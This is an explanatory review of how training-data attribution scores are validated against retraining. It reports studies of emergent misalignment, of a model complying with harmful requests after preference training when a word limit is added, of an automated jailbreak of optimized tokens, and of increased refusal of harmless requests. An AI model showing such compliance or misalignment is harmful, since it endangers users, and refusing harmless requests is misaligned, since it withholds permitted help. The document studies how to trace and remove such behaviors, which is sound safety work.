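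A language-model judge reads each training example along with a description of the behavior and gives the example a score, for example from 0 to 10. The customer-service company could ask a judge to score how much each reply gives in to a customer who is wrong. The judge can use context that a word count would miss, and it doesn't need access to the trained model. But without that access, its score doesn't reflect how much the example influences the model.

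These scores are useful for choosing which data to remove in a control run. Feng and colleagues' judge found the suspicious answers in the Catholicism dataset, but only retraining showed that they mattered.

Without retraining, such scores can mislead in both directions. A judge would probably find nothing suspicious in the number sequences that made students prefer owls, but it would presumably give very high scores to Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AIs, whose apparent effect reversed after post-training.

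## Testing attribution scores against retraining

People often treat attribution scores as predictions of what retraining would show. Researchers test these scores in four ways, but only the first two in the table involve the counterfactual that a control run measures.

| Test | Procedure | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodeling score | Train on many random subsets of the data and compare the results with the scores | How the model changes when random groups of examples are missing |
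| Removal and retraining | Remove the highest-scored examples, train again, and compare with random removal | How the model changes when that group is missing |
| Tail patch | Train the finished model briefly on the highest-scored examples | Whether more training on them changes the output now |
| Retrieval | Check whether the known source of a fact ranks near the top | Whether the method finds documents that contain the answer |

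### Random subsets of the data

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score together with TRAK, and it has become the standard test. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, typically half its size.
2. Train on each subset with several seeds, and average the output of interest, such as the loss on one test question.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
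4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results, and average it over many test questions.

A perfect method scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. The test takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a faster attribution method, trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each of 100 subsets.

The score depends on the order of the predicted effects but not on their size. For the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the influence function gets a perfect score because its summed scores rank the means of all six pairs correctly. Yet it underestimates by a quarter how much removing the 6 changes the mean.

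Random halves also differ from the removals in most control runs. If 50 documents cause a behavior, a random half of the data will usually contain between 18 and 32 of them and will almost never exclude all 50. A method can therefore do well on this test and still be wrong about what happens when all 50 are removed.

Noise between seeds pushes the score toward zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this bias for an ordinary correlation:

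**measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)**

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so with five seeds the measured correlation would be only 77% of the true one. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, so it would be 96%. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct the measured correlation. Using this correction, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

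In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients, 0.184. EK-FAC's ordinary correlation was 0.295, so its predictions accounted for roughly 9% of the variation between retrained models. Noise is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall. With the λ that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2, even a single seed per subset would lower a true score of 0.30 only to about 0.25.

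They also tested MAGIC by fine-tuning one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on text mostly about hazardous biology, scoring every token, and retraining without the top 10%. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that exact scores can find the tokens that matter in a short fine-tuning run.

Adding up scores assumes that examples don't interact. In an experiment with twelve groups of training data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.164 with retraining results when they included interactions, and 0.031 when they used only individual scores. Both correlations are weak, but the linear datamodeling score would measure only the second.

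### A brief update on the top examples

In a tail patch, the researcher takes one training step on the highest-scored examples and measures how much the output's probability changes. This requires no retraining, so it is practical for large models. According to *LoRIF*, methods that did well on the linear datamodeling score also did well on tail patches, except for one that compares the model's internal representations of texts. That exception matters because researchers often use similar methods to study behavior.

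Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used tail patches to test a new method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. The method trains one copy of the model toward a generated sentence and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. After one training step on the top 20 passages from a Wikipedia corpus, the sentence's probability changed by 77% on average. The change was 68% with passages chosen by the search formula BM25, 10% with those chosen by TrackStar and 9% with random passages.

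The test somewhat favors this method. For small steps, training on a sentence changes the loss on a passage about as much as training on the passage changes the loss on the sentence, so the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. The test also counts a fall in probability as a success, although a passage that makes a sentence less likely is very unlikely to be its source.

Berdoz and colleagues therefore also checked their scores by retraining. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages (0.1% to 0.6% of a small corpus of books) and trained the model again from scratch. Loss on the generated sentences rose more when they removed the passages their method ranked highest than when they removed the top passages from three other methods. This supports the ranking, but the test covered only four sentences, and they report no results for removing random passages.

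### Finding known sources

Retrieval tests need data with a known source, so Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They changed one property of the dataset at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, while EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. Changing the number of different facts had less effect.

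Older benchmarks differ in several of these properties at once, so it is hard to tell why BM25 beats gradient methods on some and loses on others. On the invented functions, BM25 did well because each function has a unique name.

Recall can drop with redundant documents even when the attribution scores are accurate. As with the two documents about the bridge, an accurate leave-one-out score for each of 50 redundant documents would be near zero, and a retrieval test counts that as an error. Giving high scores to irrelevant documents that share the question's wording is a clearer failure, because those documents don't contain the answer.

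Yu and colleagues changed the loss and the way tokens are averaged, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both changes applied. To test whether the methods had really become better at finding causes, they removed the top-scored documents from another dataset of facts and retrained with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens, which had helped greatly on the invented facts, changed the result by at most six points.

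Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made retrieval harder with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and look-alikes whose answers they had removed or altered. Across nine models trained on the articles, the best standard search method put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a scorer trained on known pairs of answers and sources did so 52.2% of the time. They present finding a source as a different question from whether that source caused the answer, which seems right because an auditor may want a supporting document even if the model would have known the answer without it.

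Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern, and kept the test items that only the model trained with them got right. They then measured what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential showed the pattern. The share was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 reached 100%. For facts about the world, it was at most 35%.

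Many of the other influential sentences were related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Such sentences may be real causes even though they are counted as errors in a retrieval test. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues in which removing this kind of indirect evidence lowered grammatical accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

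The results for facts are harder to interpret. The filtered Wikipedia model missed 261 facts that the full model got right, but its accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus was only 3.2 points lower, or about 103 facts. It must therefore have gotten about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. With one seed per model, some of the 261 losses were probably also due to chance, and no method could trace those to the removed sentences.

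### A positive control for behavior

Most of these tests concern single facts or passages, but Rosser and Lee (2026), in an Alignment Forum post, tested whether attribution methods can find the data behind a behavior. As a positive control, they mixed 6,000 examples of harmful financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained on the rest.

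| What chose the removed examples | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72 |
| Chance | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| The true labels | 6,000 | 0.00 |

Random removal left the data half harmful but still lowered the rate by almost 5 points, probably because the model trained on less data. Without that baseline, filtering with EK-FAC would have seemed to remove about a third of the misalignment. It lowered the rate by 1.8 points more than random removal did. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, even if we ignore variation between seeds and questions.

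The activation method removed slightly fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. It may have found more influential examples, or the difference may be due to chance, and one result per condition isn't enough to tell which.

The judge had an easy task because the harmful advice was visible in the text. Grad-based methods may still be useful for this kind of problem, despite EK-FAC's poor result. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that such methods reliably reduced emergent misalignment in its experiments and worked best when the training data was very unlike the test questions.

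### Broad behaviors in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to behaviors that appear when OLMo 3 7B becomes an assistant. They fine-tuned the midtrained model with LoRA on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of its published fine-tuning data, and measured seven behaviors with 100 questions each:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
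- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents generally reduced these behaviors no more than removing a random 10%. Removing the top 25% did little better. Refusal was the exception, and probes and judges were the best at finding the documents behind it.

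The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or around 50, combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 documents chosen for this behavior did not make the model say it any less.

One probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks. But the resulting model scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior too, so it had apparently failed to become an assistant. Measuring only the target behavior would have made this failed run look like a success.

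In another experiment, which didn't depend on attribution, researchers deleted every double asterisk, the code for bold text, from the training documents. The share of answers with bold text did not fall, so choosing the wrong documents can't explain the failure in this case.

They also trained models only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. These models showed all the behaviors except refusal, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. When they added the quarter of documents that the judge or probe had scored highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal appeared. Together with the removal result, this is strong evidence that those documents teach refusal in this setup.

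### Elicited behavior or redundant data

Rosser and Lee suggest that most of these behaviors were elicited rather than taught. They think midtraining had already given the model an assistant persona with many traits, and that almost any assistant-like data brings out the whole persona. OLMo 3's midtraining data includes Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers that also supplied some of the later fine-tuning data.

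Their other tests mostly support this. Starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on nearly every behavior and closed the gap completely on some. It did not increase refusal, and it left a clear gap for bold text and validation of feelings. In another test, they cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behavior appeared and let both models continue. The midtrained model produced most of the behaviors itself, but refusal and validation of feelings seemed to be new in the fine-tuned model.

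If midtraining had supplied the behaviors, filtering should work better on a model without midtraining. When the removals were repeated for two behaviors on the pretrained model, filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validation of feelings.

Elicitation probably best explains the behaviors that coding data alone produced at full strength. It doesn't explain validation of feelings, which appeared to be taught but still persisted after the removals. Redundancy may explain that behavior better, because many documents with a sympathetic tone could teach the habit without using the phrase. The judge may also have used the wrong criteria. It was instructed to ignore the document's topic and given examples mostly about compliance and deference, which suit harmful advice better than emotional support. The positive control shows that these instructions worked for financial advice,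 but they may not work for every behavior.

The setup limits the conclusion further. The fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model. The tests therefore partly measured whether the model behaved like an assistant at all. A short LoRA run also leaves the model close to its starting point, so it is more likely to bring out existing behaviors than to teach new ones. The full dataset is about 100 times as large and could teach behaviors that the sample only brings out.

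A hundred questions per behavior are also too few to rule out modest effects. If each answer is scored yes or no for a behavior and half are yes, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7 percentage points, not counting variation between seeds. The experiment is good evidence that no small group of documents accounts for most of these behaviors, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

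### A harmful behavior from preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a more successful case. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

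The training data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. To build a probe, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that the model refused before this training and complied with afterwards, and averaged the difference in activations between the two answers. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answers matched the probe. In the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

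They retrained from the checkpoint before preference training after each of three changes:

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe beat random removal, a language-model judge and a gradient method. With the smallest removals, the judge and the gradient method did better than the probe. Once the probe was built, ranking the data with it cost about $30 in compute, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

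The three reductions are not directly comparable. Swapping removes bad examples and adds good ones, so the 78% combines both effects. The third change probably removed far more data than the first. If the 20 source models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the top 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of choosing which models to drop, each resulting in a different set, and the 84% comes from the most effective one. Swapping slightly lowered mathematics scores, and both removal and swapping made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

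This result and Rosser and Lee's are more compatible than they first appear. Both studies found that filtering can change whether a model refuses. In Goodfire's data, the accepted answers also directly demonstrated the new behavior, which the model did not show before training and showed afterward only with an unusual kind of prompt.

### When the cause looks harmless

A judge is less useful when the suspect data looks ordinary. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, removed the top 20%, and trained three small models on the rest with three seeds each. On the Qwen model, an automated attack that adds a string of optimized tokens to harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% when a judge chose the 20% to remove.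 Gradient filtering lowered the rate by 8 points on the Llama model and 7 on the Olmo model, and it also beat random removal.

Reddy and colleagues noticed that the removed data contained many failed attempts to run code and many arithmetic word problems. They rightly call these patterns suggestive. The retraining shows that removing the whole group helped, but testing whether either pattern was responsible would take another run.

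In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, which has no new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it. They also warn that the examples that mattered most in a past run may not be the most useful in the next.

Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the pretraining documents that made a small Pythia model toxic. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of shared function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalized specific tokens during training, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The influence scores contained useful information, but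 removing whole documents was the wrong way to use it.

### When scores can replace a control run

The evidence suggests that attribution scores can stand in for a control run under three conditions. The behavior should be narrow, meaning that training on unrelated data doesn't produce it. Its source should be a distinct group of examples that the rest of the data doesn't duplicate. The attribution method should also have passed a positive control with a similar behavior, the same kind of training and a similar proportion of suspect data.

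Suppose the customer-service company wants to screen new transcripts every month. It could mix transcripts known to cause agreement with falsehoods into neutral ones, let a judge choose which to remove, and retrain. If the behavior disappears, but persists when the same amount is removed at random, the company could reasonably use the judge on later batches without retraining each time. However, the neutral transcripts alone raised agreement from 2% to 12%, and scoring individual transcripts is unlikely to trace that increase to particular ones.

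Half the examples in Rosser and Lee's positive control were harmful, and their judge flagged 97.3% of the harmful examples and 2.7% of the ordinary ones. The proportion of harmful examples matters because, with the same error rates, the judge would flag about 243 harmful examples and 670 ordinary ones in a dataset of 25,000 that was 1% harmful. Removing all the flagged examples might still work, but most of them would have nothing to do with the behavior.

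Validating attribution scores also takes several training runs, so using them in place of retraining saves compute only when the same kind of question will come up many times. Even then, the scores are better for choosing what to filter than for estimating how much the behavior will change, since few of these methods have passed a test of effect size.

In most other cases, scores can only be used to choose which data to test in a confirming run. That run should leave out the top-scored group, and its control should leave out an equal amount of random data. Both models also need to be tested on unrelated behavior, to catch failures like the one with ethical frameworks. If removing the group has no effect, a useful next step is to add it to unrelated data and train on the mix. If the behavior then appears, the group is enough to cause it, but other data can cause it too. If it doesn't, the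 method probably chose the wrong examples, or the behavior depends on a combination of data.

Scores mislead most when no small group of examples is responsible. Every method still produces a ranking, and the top documents may look like a convincing explanation. For example, a reader would naturally attribute a model's use of "your feelings are valid" to the few dozen documents that contain the phrase, even if those documents weren't responsible. Scores for single examples can also understate the influence of the responsible documents when those documents are redundant. A retrieval test can't reveal either problem, since it only checks whether a document contains the answer.
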